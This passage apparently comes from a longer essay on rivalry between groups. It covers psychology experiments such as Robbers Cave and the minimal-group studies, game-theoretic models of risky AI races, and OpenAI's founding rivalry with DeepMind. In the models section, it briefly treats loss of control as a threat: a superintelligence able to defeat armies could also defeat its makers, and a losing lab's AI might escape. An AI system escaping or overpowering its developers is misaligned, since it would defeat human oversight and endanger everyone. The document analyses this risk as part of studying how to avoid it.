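In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif brought 22 boys, most of them aged eleven, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. His team had chosen boys as alike as possible, all from stable middle-class Protestant families and each from a different school. The researchers, posing as camp staff, kept the boys in two separate groups for about a week, then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests with prizes only for the winners. The groups, who called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, soon burned flags. The Art of Manliness' *The Untold Story Behind the Famous Robbers Cave Experiment* also mentions night raids and fistfights.

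Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help. Sherif then gave them "superordinate goals", which both groups wanted and neither could reach alone. In one case, the camp's water supply failed and the staff blamed vandals. According to Age of the Sage, the groups searched the pipes separately, growing thirstier, until they met at a nearly full tank and worked together on its blocked outlet.

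It took several shared tasks to change the boys' behaviour. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues measured the change in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1954) by asking the boys to name their friends. After the tournament, 6% of the Rattlers' choices and 8% of the Eagles' went to boys in the other group. After the shared tasks, less than a week later, the figures were 36% and 23%, though most friendships were still within the group.

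Sherif had run a similar camp in New York State the year before, and it had failed. The psychologist Gina Perry reconstructed it from his archive for her book *The Lost Boys*. The boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff secretly damaged one group's belongings to start a fight, the boys suspected the adults instead of each other. In its review, Publishers Weekly calls the book unsatisfying as history but agrees that Perry uncovers deep flaws in Sherif's work. According to Blackwell's, none of the former campers she interviewed, by then in their seventies, had known they were part of an experiment.

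Robbers Cave is therefore better evidence that hostility between groups can be created than that it arises by itself. It had only two groups, no comparison camp without a tournament, and staff who wanted the boys to fight. The New York camp suggests that people who are friends before they become rivals are harder to turn against each other, but the two camps differed in many ways, so comparing them cannot prove this.

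### Groups with nothing to fight over

The Rattlers and Eagles competed for real prizes, but Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at Bristol, wanted to know what would happen without any conflict. According to Psychology Rocks' *Tajfel et al (1970)*, he asked 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 to estimate the number of dots on a screen, then told each boy he was an overestimator or an underestimator, though he had assigned the labels at random. Each boy then divided points, worth money, between pairs of other boys. Lumen Learning notes that no boy could give points to himself. Even so, the typical boy favoured his own group when choosing between one of its members and a boy from the other group.

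Tajfel next tested 48 boys, whom he grouped by their supposed preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky. In some choices, a boy could give his own group more points only by reducing its lead over the other group. One scale ran from 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. Each step added one point for his own side and two for the other. A boy who cared only about his own side's points would pick 19 and 25. If he also subtracted w times the other side's points, as in the earlier example of ill will, he should switch to 7 and 1 once w passed 0.5. The boys' choices leaned towards a larger lead at the expense of their own side's total, though a wish to be fair weakened this tendency.

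The boys' choices may not show enmity between the groups, because each boy's own pay depended on what other boys gave him. If he expected his group to look after its members, favouring them was his part in an exchange. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of the games psychologists use, separates this expectation from a real preference for one's own group. Handing out points was also the boys' only task, and the group label was almost the only thing they knew about one another. Real enmity between groups that had existed for minutes would be alarming, since a w of 0.25 was enough to make racing the better choice in the earlier assurance game.

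### Why groups compete more than individuals

Starting in the 1980s, Chester Insko, John Schopler and colleagues at the University of North Carolina compared how pairs of individuals and pairs of groups played the same prisoner's dilemma. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues pooled 130 such comparisons and found that groups generally competed more than individuals did. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect.

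*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) reports one of the largest single experiments. The researchers told 398 students at the University of Southampton that they would make one choice, either as individuals or as members of a group of about ten whose majority vote would decide. In the standard version, each side got 60 credits if both cooperated and 40 if both competed. If only one side competed, it got 80 and the other got 20. Other versions gave one side more power over the results. The group members never met and the vote was not real, so any difference between the choices of individuals and group members came merely from thinking of oneself as part of a group.

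An earlier experiment shows how much the people on a person's own side can affect their choices. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested 236 women at the same university, who could talk to their opponent by video for a minute before choosing. Half expected to discuss their decision afterwards with the two people seated on their side of the laboratory. For some participants, these two were teammates who would share their winnings, and for others they were just people taking the same test.

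| Experiment | Individuals who competed | Group members who competed |
|---|---|---|
| Wildschut and Insko, all versions | 63% | 74% |
| Wildschut and Insko, equal power only | 43% | 69% |
| Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, private choice | 17% | 26% |
| Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, choice to be discussed | 14% | 50% |

The difference in the private condition was too small to rule out chance. About half of the group members believed their teammates wanted them to compete, whether or not they expected to discuss the choice. They were much more likely to act on that belief when they expected to face those teammates. This kind of loyalty is closer to obligation than to affection, and it could lead a team to compete even if most of its members privately preferred not to.

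Wildschut and Insko also asked participants to rate their reasons on a seven-point scale. Group members scored about 0.9 points higher than individuals on wanting to earn more than the other side, 0.7 higher on wanting to earn as much as possible, and 0.4 higher on distrust. The wish to win, which w stands for, also best matched the pattern of choices. But participants gave these ratings after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying their decisions.

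Belonging to a group also gives people excuses to compete. A competitive choice that would look greedy from an individual can pass for generosity towards teammates, and being in a group makes it easier to avoid personal blame. Conscience does not always restrain them. Wildschut and Insko cite experiments in which people prone to guilt competed less than others one-to-one, but more than others on behalf of a group when something drew their attention to its members' welfare.

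Being stronger made players more likely to compete. In the unequal versions of the game, 80% of the stronger players competed, compared with 65% of the weaker ones. The stronger players also cared more about winning but were no more afraid, so fear cannot explain the difference.

Being behind in a race has a different effect, pushing players toward unsafe moves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs for a prize. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but each unsafe move raised the chance that the winner would lose everything. Players were no more careful when this chance could reach 90% than when it stopped at 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict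 their behaviour either.

When two players were level and one had just played safe, the odds that this player would make an unsafe move next were roughly 80 to 90% higher if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. A rival's last move is also partly a response to the player's own moves, which makes the rival's influence harder to isolate. Each participant played alone, with no group to be loyal to, so competition for a prize was enough to produce a race.

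### Helping one's own side without harming the other

In most of these games, a player must choose between helping her own group and being considerate to the rival group, so a player who competes may be motivated by love of her group, dislike of the rival, or both. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate"*, designed a game that separates the two motives.

Two groups of three play, and each player starts with ten tokens. She can keep a token, put it in a pool that benefits only her own group, or put it in a pool that benefits her group and harms the other. Each token changes the players' earnings as follows:

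| Use of one token | The player | Each teammate | Each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in the helping pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Put it in the harming pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

A selfish player keeps her tokens, because contributing one costs her 1. A loyal player contributes, because her group then gains 3 in total instead of 2. Both pools benefit her group equally, so a player who is only loyal has no reason to choose the harming pool. Harming the rivals costs nothing extra, so a player who minds their success at all should choose that pool, which means the game can detect even a very small w.

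The players put almost all of their contributions into the helping pool. When teammates could talk before playing, they gave more to each other but did not harm their rivals any more than when they couldn't talk.

An older version, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, has no helping pool, so a player can help her group only by harming the other group. People still contribute substantial amounts. With these payoffs, if all six players contribute every token, each gains 30 from her own group and loses 30 to the other, ending with nothing. Each would have had 20 if they had all kept their tokens, or 30 if they had all used a helping pool.

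Whether the same loyalty makes everyone richer or ruins everyone thus depends on which of the two games they are playing. An engineer who wants her company to do well can improve its product, make it safer or release it sooner. If customers, investors and managers reward only the early release, her loyalty will intensify a race even if she wishes the rival company no harm. It need not have that effect if she can help the company in another way.

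Halevy's groups were artificial, so their members had little reason for hatred. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) repeated the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. These players, too, were mostly reluctant to harm the other group, except when the division between the groups was moral. In another version, players could choose between helping only their own group and helping both. They were more likely to help only their own when there was more enmity between the groups.

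This helps to reconcile the game with Tajfel's experiment on taste in painters, though less so with his dot experiment, where some choices included penalties. The boys in the painter experiment could give others fewer points but could not take any away, and people seem more willing to withhold a benefit than to cause a loss. Keeping a safety technique within a lab withholds a benefit, so the lab's staff may find it easier than sabotage. The exception for moral divisions also matters because national rivals often describe each other in moral terms, as Strauss did when he argued for the hydrogen bomb.

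### When each side misreads the other

Rivals can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to win it. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed US senators and people standing in for the Soviet political elite, reviewed both countries' public statements, and concluded that the nuclear arms race might be a "perceptual dilemma". In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) defines this as a situation in which each side likes mutual arms reductions best, wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and thinks that the other would most like to arm alone.

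Suppose both countries have the payoffs of the assurance game, but each thinks the other has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Country A expects B to arm whatever A does, because arming is the best strategy in a prisoner's dilemma. A therefore puts the chance that B will hold back at zero. It would need that chance to be two thirds to hold back itself, so it arms. B reasons in the same way. Each takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right, although both would have preferred to disarm together.

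To correct this mistake, each side needs evidence of what the other would do if it felt safe. Inspecting weapons would not provide that evidence, because both sides really are arming and an inspector would confirm it. Plous (1987) tested two ways of providing it in a laboratory. One strategy copied the other player's last move, and the other cooperated unconditionally at first, then began copying. Opening with cooperation helped more when the players had misread each other than in a true prisoner's dilemma, while plain copying kept the competition going. Plous later proposed a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, so that the side taking them would not be exposed for long.

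The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker than the logic. Senators may say they prefer disarmament because it sounds better than wanting superiority, and stand-ins are a poor substitute for Soviet leaders. For his 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted, which measures how outsiders saw the two powers. When other researchers surveyed Australian politicians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners, more described a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma.

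Plous also accepts that American and Soviet preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. A country can also be wrong to assume that its rival is merely frightened. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept growing after the United States gave up its own, and a conciliatory American gesture would have had to overcome the interests of the people who ran the Soviet programme.

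### What reduced the rivalry

Sherif's remedy is easy to misapply. Thirst brought the boys together because neither group could fix the water supply by itself. A shared danger does not have that effect if each side thinks it could deal with the danger alone, as an AI lab might if it believes that its own methods are the safest. (Proposals to give rival researchers a common identity depend on a similar condition.)

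Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues found that the difference in competitiveness between groups and individuals was larger when the two sides could communicate freely. Individuals may gain more from talking because they use it to agree to cooperate and then keep to the agreement, so the finding doesn't show that talking makes groups more hostile. The difference was also larger when members decided as a group rather than individually, and when the conflict of interest was severe.

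The difference also stayed about the same over six rounds in an experiment by Insko and colleagues, which the University of Oregon summarises in its course notes. The opponent's behaviour seems to matter more than repetition. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues found a smaller difference when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate both cooperation and competition. But reciprocity also prolongs early competition, as it did among Plous's players and in the AI race experiment, so it works best when one side starts by holding back.

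The most direct remedy was to change the available choices. When groups played Halevy's game repeatedly, the option to help their own side without harming the other significantly reduced conflict. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* reports that people given a chance to help the other group also became less inclined to harm it.

### From students to ministries and companies

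Almost all of these participants were young, and the stakes were tiny, with no risk of war or bankruptcy. The women in the 2015 experiment all received the same extra pound, whatever they chose. Four fifths of Wildschut and Insko's participants were women, most of them White British. Their overall difference between groups and individuals was only just statistically significant, and they had not registered their predictions in advance.

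Researchers have found the discontinuity effect among Dutch and Japanese participants and outside matrix games. In one experiment, groups folded and traded origami for money, and a group with the power to confiscate the others' work showed what the experimenters called "remarkable callousness". In diary studies by Pemberton and colleagues, which Wildschut and Insko cite, people recorded their everyday encounters, and those between groups were again more competitive than those between individuals. Diaries avoid the artificial setting of the laboratory, but they share a weakness of archival evidence, because people choose which groups to join and groups may meet mainly when they have something to compete for.

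Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This makes it harder to dismiss a finding just because the participants were students.

The bigger difference is in the organisations. A minister or chief executive decides with colleagues, answers to a cabinet or board, and often faces a severe conflict of interest, and each of these conditions increased competition in the laboratory. Earlier bargaining research reviewed by Wildschut, van Horen and Hart also found that negotiators who had to answer to their own side made fewer concessions and were less likely to reach an agreement. But ministries and companies have time to think, can write contracts, and will deal with the same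 rivals for years. The 50% result among Southampton students cannot be converted into a probability that a government will race. Surveys about AI rivalry with China are closer to the people and stakes concerned, but they don't measure what people do when a rival is about to move.

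## Models of risky races, 2013 to 2026

The experiments on rival groups show how readily people start to compete, but they don't measure how much harm the rivalry does when the prize is a dangerous technology. Since 2013, researchers have used mathematical models of races to study that harm. Nobody can test these models against a real race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task). But modellers can change one factor while keeping everything else fixed, and several of these models vary the enmity between competitors in this way.

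### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is x − s, and the highest score wins.
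- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is small, the teams differ little in skill, so skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

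Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so turning a loss into a win gains it se. On the other hand, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

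se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). For two teams with µ = 1, that probability is 50% at full enmity and falls to zero if enmity is halved.

In the next case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing the same gain against the same loss gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

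If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter, and the gap between their capabilities is Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up would have to set its own below s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

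With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Two | Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Two | Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |
| Five | Nothing | 80% | 60% |
| Five | Its own capability | 83% | 72% |
| Five | Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, because a team cuts corners only to stop a rival from winning. The size of the reduction depends heavily on µ. The risk falls from 50% to zero because, at e = 0.5, µ = 1 is exactly the level at which full precautions become worthwhile. At e = 0.6 the risk is already 17%, and if µ were 0.5, halving the enmity would reduce the risk only from 75% to 50%.

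The table is also consistent with the earlier suggestion that ill will does more harm between two countries than among several labs. When teams know nothing, raising enmity from half to full adds 50 percentage points of risk with two teams and 20 with five. When everything is public, it adds 25 points with two teams and about 16 with five. But the risk is higher with five teams than with two at both levels of enmity.

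### Why knowing more can raise the risk

With two teams and full enmity, a team that knows nothing about capabilities sets its safety at 0.5. A team that knows its own capability, x, sets its safety at x/2, so the strongest possible team also chooses 0.5 and every weaker team chooses less. A team's own low safety can hurt it only if it wins. A team that knows it is weak thinks it is unlikely to win, so it risks little by cutting safety, and stronger rivals then cut theirs to stay ahead of it.

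When teams know everyone's capability, close races are dangerous because a team with a narrow lead has to drop most of its precautions to keep it. As skill becomes more important, this danger fades more slowly than the danger when teams know only their own capability. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 4, the risk is zero if nobody knows anything, 8% if teams know only their own capability and 23% if they know everyone's. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless team wins only when both are weak, whereas if they know everyone's, the two need only be close in capability. Extra teams can therefore occasionally reduce the risk, because it is less likely that all of them are weak. If teams know only their own capability and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

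Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it may be safer for teams to keep their knowledge to themselves when enmity or the importance of skill is high, though they concede that secrecy also makes agreements harder. Their result applies to teams that each choose their own safety level. The model leaves out the case where rivals have agreed on a common level and need information to check that everyone is keeping to it.

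The 2013 model also leaves out luck, so the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a small lead in score raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20.

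Luck makes the race safer for everyone, because a state gains little by skimping on safety if chance will probably decide the outcome. Luck also affects whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the main example in Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public knowledge is safer until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. When knowledge is public, states that learn they are far behind have less reason to skimp, but states that learn they are nearly level have more. The second effect is stronger only when small leads count for a lot. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

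If research starts out uncertain and becomes predictable near the end of a race, openness about capabilities should make the race safer early on and more dangerous later. This is a problem for AI because governments and labs have the strongest reasons to look into each other's work when they think the race is almost over.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. This shows how a false belief about being behind can drive an arms race, but it is a poor test of the model. Missile counts don't measure how careful a country is, and the article distinguishes races to develop a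 new technology from races to stockpile an old one. The race to launch a satellite fits the model better. After the Soviets publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States hurried its own into orbit within four months.

In another version of the model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. If the loser's tests are as dangerous as the winner's, the risk in the example of two ignorant teams rises from 50% to 75% at full enmity and from zero to 25% at half enmity. This version fits AI better than the original because a lab that finishes second can still lose control of its system.

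### The dangerous laggard

In these models, each team chooses once how careful to be, but real developers can also wait until they understand a technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. They find that the trailing state takes this risk only if the two are highly hostile and it is close enough to the leader to have a real chance of winning.

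An example with made-up numbers shows why. It uses the 2013 values for success, a rival's success and disaster, and assumes that a state that waits will learn to make the technology perfectly safe.

| State and choice | It wins | Rival wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laggard deploys early | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Weak laggard deploys early | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Either laggard waits | 0% | 100% | 0% |
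| State level with its rival deploys early | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| State level with its rival waits | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Waiting is worth 1 − e to a laggard, where e is the level of enmity, because its rival will certainly win. Deploying early is worth 0.8 − 0.4e to the capable laggard, so it takes that risk once enmity exceeds one third. The weak laggard does so only above two thirds. If the capable laggard draws level, waiting is worth 1 − 0.5e, which is more than deploying early is worth at any level of enmity from 0 to 1. Catching up makes this state more careful because it now has something to gain by waiting.

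This result differs from the 2013 model's finding that close races are the most dangerous when capabilities are public. In that model, nobody can wait, so a close rival only adds to the pressure to skimp on safety, whereas two evenly matched states in the example can both wait for the safe version. Whether it is safer for China's AI developers to be just behind America's or level with them may therefore depend on how much safer a few more years of work would make the technology.

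The online race experiment offers some support for the laggard result, since players who were behind took more risks.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safer technology can tempt states into taking more risk. For the capable laggard with an enmity of 0.25, waiting is worth 0.75 and deploying early is worth 0.70, so it waits and there is no risk. Suppose safety researchers halve the chance that early deployment causes a disaster, from 20% to 10%, and the rival wins the remaining 50% of the time. Deploying early is now worth 0.775, so the laggard deploys and the risk rises from zero to 10%. If enmity were 0.9, the laggard would deploy with or without the research, which would therefore halve the risk. Safety research can thus increase risk between moderate rivals while reducing it between bitter ones, although further improvements would eventually bring the risk even between moderate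 rivals below the level people normally accept from a technology.

Making the technology safer, sharing information, or closing a gap can each raise or lower risk, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater enmity never raises safety, whatever the states know about each other. Enmity makes every extra chance of winning more valuable but doesn't add to the value of caution. They also find that it does the most harm in decisive races and in races where both sides' tests are dangerous. In such races, the risk can approach its maximum while enmity is still fairly low.

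### Racing by imitation

In the models so far, players work out what their rivals will do. In evolutionary models, such as those of Han and colleagues, players in a population instead copy whatever has earned others more. Abraham and colleagues list Han's 2021 work among studies of how rewards, punishments and sanctions between competitors could promote cooperation in a race.

To see what imitation does, suppose companies race repeatedly in pairs for a prize worth 1. A reckless company works one and a half times as fast as a careful one, but loses its prize to an accident with probability p. Per unit of time, two careful companies earn 0.5 each, and two reckless ones earn 0.75(1 − p) each. When a reckless company races a careful one, the reckless company earns 1.5(1 − p) and the careful one earns nothing.

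Two careful companies do better than two reckless ones once p passes one third. But until p passes two thirds, a company facing a careful rival does better by being reckless. Between those values, recklessness spreads until nobody is careful, and everyone ends up poorer than if all had been careful. Above two thirds, the outcome depends on how many companies are careful at the start. If half are, caution spreads only when p is above 78%.

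A fine could remove the temptation to be reckless. At p = 50%, a company facing a careful rival earns 0.75 by being reckless and 0.5 by being careful, so the fine would have to exceed 0.25. At p = 20%, the same fine would be a mistake from the companies' point of view, since they would all earn more by being reckless. People outside the companies might disagree, but the example doesn't include their payoffs.

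The companies in this population feel no loyalty or ill will. The result comes from the assumption that they copy success without asking what will happen if everyone else does too. A lab behaves this way when it adopts a competitor's release schedule because the competitor is growing faster. To an outsider, this might look like determination to beat the other lab.

### When holding back is in a state's own interest

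Other modellers question whether winning the race is worth the risk. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as an assurance game, or "trust dilemma". Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, behave rationally and care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that anyone who accepts these beliefs should want to avoid the race.

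If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, nuclear-armed rivals would have good reason to attack an unfinished project to build it. An American project could escape this danger if China failed to see what was at stake, but then America would have no Chinese rival to race against. America could also try to hide the project, but the data centres and power it would need would make that hard. Or China might hold off because it believed it could win, but that would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

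The second danger is loss of control. A system strong enough to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers, and it would probably become that strong only by improving very fast, which would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

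The conclusion depends on the claim that even racing alone is worse for a state than joint restraint. In the paper's illustrative numbers, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Ill will would have to be strong to make racing the better reply to restraint. If each side subtracted w times the other's payoff from its own, as in the earlier example, w would have to exceed 0.8.

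But another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It also regards Chinese domination as being as bad as losing control (full enmity), so it builds. By the same reasoning, America would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Whether the trust required is 11% or 90% depends on the probability a careful government assigns to losing control or starting a war, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately don't estimate the probability of losing control.

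Abraham and colleagues calculate when a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Let A be the value of being first, B the value of being second, x a cautious country's chance of beating one that accelerates, and c the harm from the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if x is 0.3, A is 100 and B is 40, a country gains 12 by accelerating, so it races against a cautious rival whenever c is below 12. If the country resents its rival's success, B falls and the gain grows.

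In this model, the whole cost c falls on both countries as soon as one of them accelerates. If its rival is already accelerating, a country adds no danger by accelerating too, so it always does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If so, a country might sometimes do better to hold back even when its rival accelerates.

They also let countries invest over many rounds, with some chance that human-level AI arrives in each. Suppose c is 10, so that acceleration is worth a net 2 when the AI arrives, and each country sticks to one strategy throughout. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, restraint is stable as long as cautious work earns at least 0.22 more per round than accelerated work until then. If the chance is 50%, cautious work must earn at least 2 more. A country or company can therefore be patient while human-level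 AI is distant and lose that patience as it gets closer, even if its feelings about its rival stay the same. Root also extends a race model to include existential and systemic risks that accumulate, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### What a pause leads to

The 2026 paper on a moratorium by Roussel and colleagues gives each of two states a choice between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, with none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs C. If the other state pauses, a state should pause too when C is at least

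W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

Here s, the safety of racing, is 0.85, σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and q is the state's chance of losing if both pause. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold for C of about 1.6, below which both race. Once C passes about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races. Between the two thresholds, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Doubling σ lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, and so does reducing W to 0.7.

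If one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a racing state gains on a pausing one, it should pause whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4. The laggard, however, will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, a responsible leader pauses while its rival tries to overtake it. This result requires only a yes-or-no choice and enough luck for the weaker side to win, without any frustration or hostility in the laggard beyond what W already includes.

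Roussel and colleagues' model differs from the 2013 model mostly in scale, although they present the large harm from losing control as a departure. If payoffs are rescaled so that a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, their model has an enmity of W/(1 + C). A winner-takes-all race has an enmity of 0.5 when C = 1 and 0.1 when C = 9. Enmity in these models therefore reflects both how much a state minds its rival's success and how little it minds a catastrophe. A government that becomes more frightened of AI has lower enmity in this sense, even if its attitude toward its rival hasn't changed.

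In this model, a pause delays superintelligence until it is perfectly safe. One state still wins then, so W affects whether pausing is worthwhile. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, joint restraint means that nobody builds. Neither side can then lose to the other while both hold back, and the level of risk at which the game becomes an assurance game doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. Rivalry should therefore do more damage to an agreement that only slows the race than to a lasting ban that both sides trust.

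A comment on that post suggests that the loser's AI could also escape control. If the risk is high enough, building is a mistake even when the rival is building. Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to find the opposite, because states in their model took fewer precautions when the loser's tests were made dangerous. But those states are already in the race and can only decide how careful to be. When a state can stay out, shared danger gives it a reason to do so.

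### Where enmity comes from, and who decides

All of these models take enmity, or the payoffs that represent it, as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity can arise because states are already rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be very harmful. They suggest that the United States would have accepted less risk during the Second World War if Britain, rather than Germany, had been building the bomb. But even bitter rivals would not take great risks to be first with a slightly better tank.

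Only the first source involves loyalty, and the models cannot separate it from the second. A lab director who wants her company to win may have the same e as one who fears what a careless competitor would do, but evidence that the competitor is careful would reassure only the second director.

Enmity can also change during a race. At Robbers Cave, the boys became hostile after the tournament began, and a race for AI might make companies or countries hostile too. In the 2013 model with two ignorant teams and µ = 1, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%. If the extra danger then increased the teams' enmity, the risk would keep climbing, but none of these models includes that feedback.

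These models also treat each country or company as a single person. Roussel and colleagues admit this limitation and point to elections, which can lead a governing party to make choices that hurt the country in the long run. Leaders may also have private reasons to race. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that superintelligence could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a loss to the state, but the person who would hold that power might see it as a gain.

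Researchers and their leaders can also differ in enmity. Suppose the directors of two labs have an enmity of 1 and their researchers an enmity of 0.5, perhaps because the researchers have friends at the other lab. In the simplest version of the 2013 model, the risk of disaster is 50% if the directors set the precautions and zero if the researchers do. The models don't include the actions researchers might take, such as refusing to work on an unsafe system, warning the public, resigning, or making an agreement with their counterparts, as Szilard tried to do in 1939.

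## Rival labs and rival nations take shape, 2015 to 2022

In the early 2010s, AI researchers had few rival camps to choose between. They posted their papers online for free, often with the code, and moved easily between universities, companies and countries. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind were competing to build general AI, and the United States was trying to stop China from buying the chips it would need to do the same. The AI systems of this period were weak by today's standards, and several of the promises people made then no longer hold.

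### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no and that, if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Anthropic's later "calculated bet" rests on the same premise, that AI is coming regardless.

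Altman and Musk founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. The founders' emails became public largely because Musk later sued the company. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury rejected his claims without ruling on their merits. The emails are better evidence of motive than memoirs, because the founders wrote them before they knew the outcome, but the two sides in the lawsuit chose many of the emails that are public.

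Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists a November 2015 message in which Musk proposed calling the new lab "Freemind", to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company came first.

The neutrality ended once OpenAI had to compete with DeepMind for researchers. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff huge counteroffers. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore other offers. Two months later, Brockman described one scientist he would have liked to hire as "a DeepMind loyalist". Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind",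 and added that the rival lab was causing him extreme mental stress.

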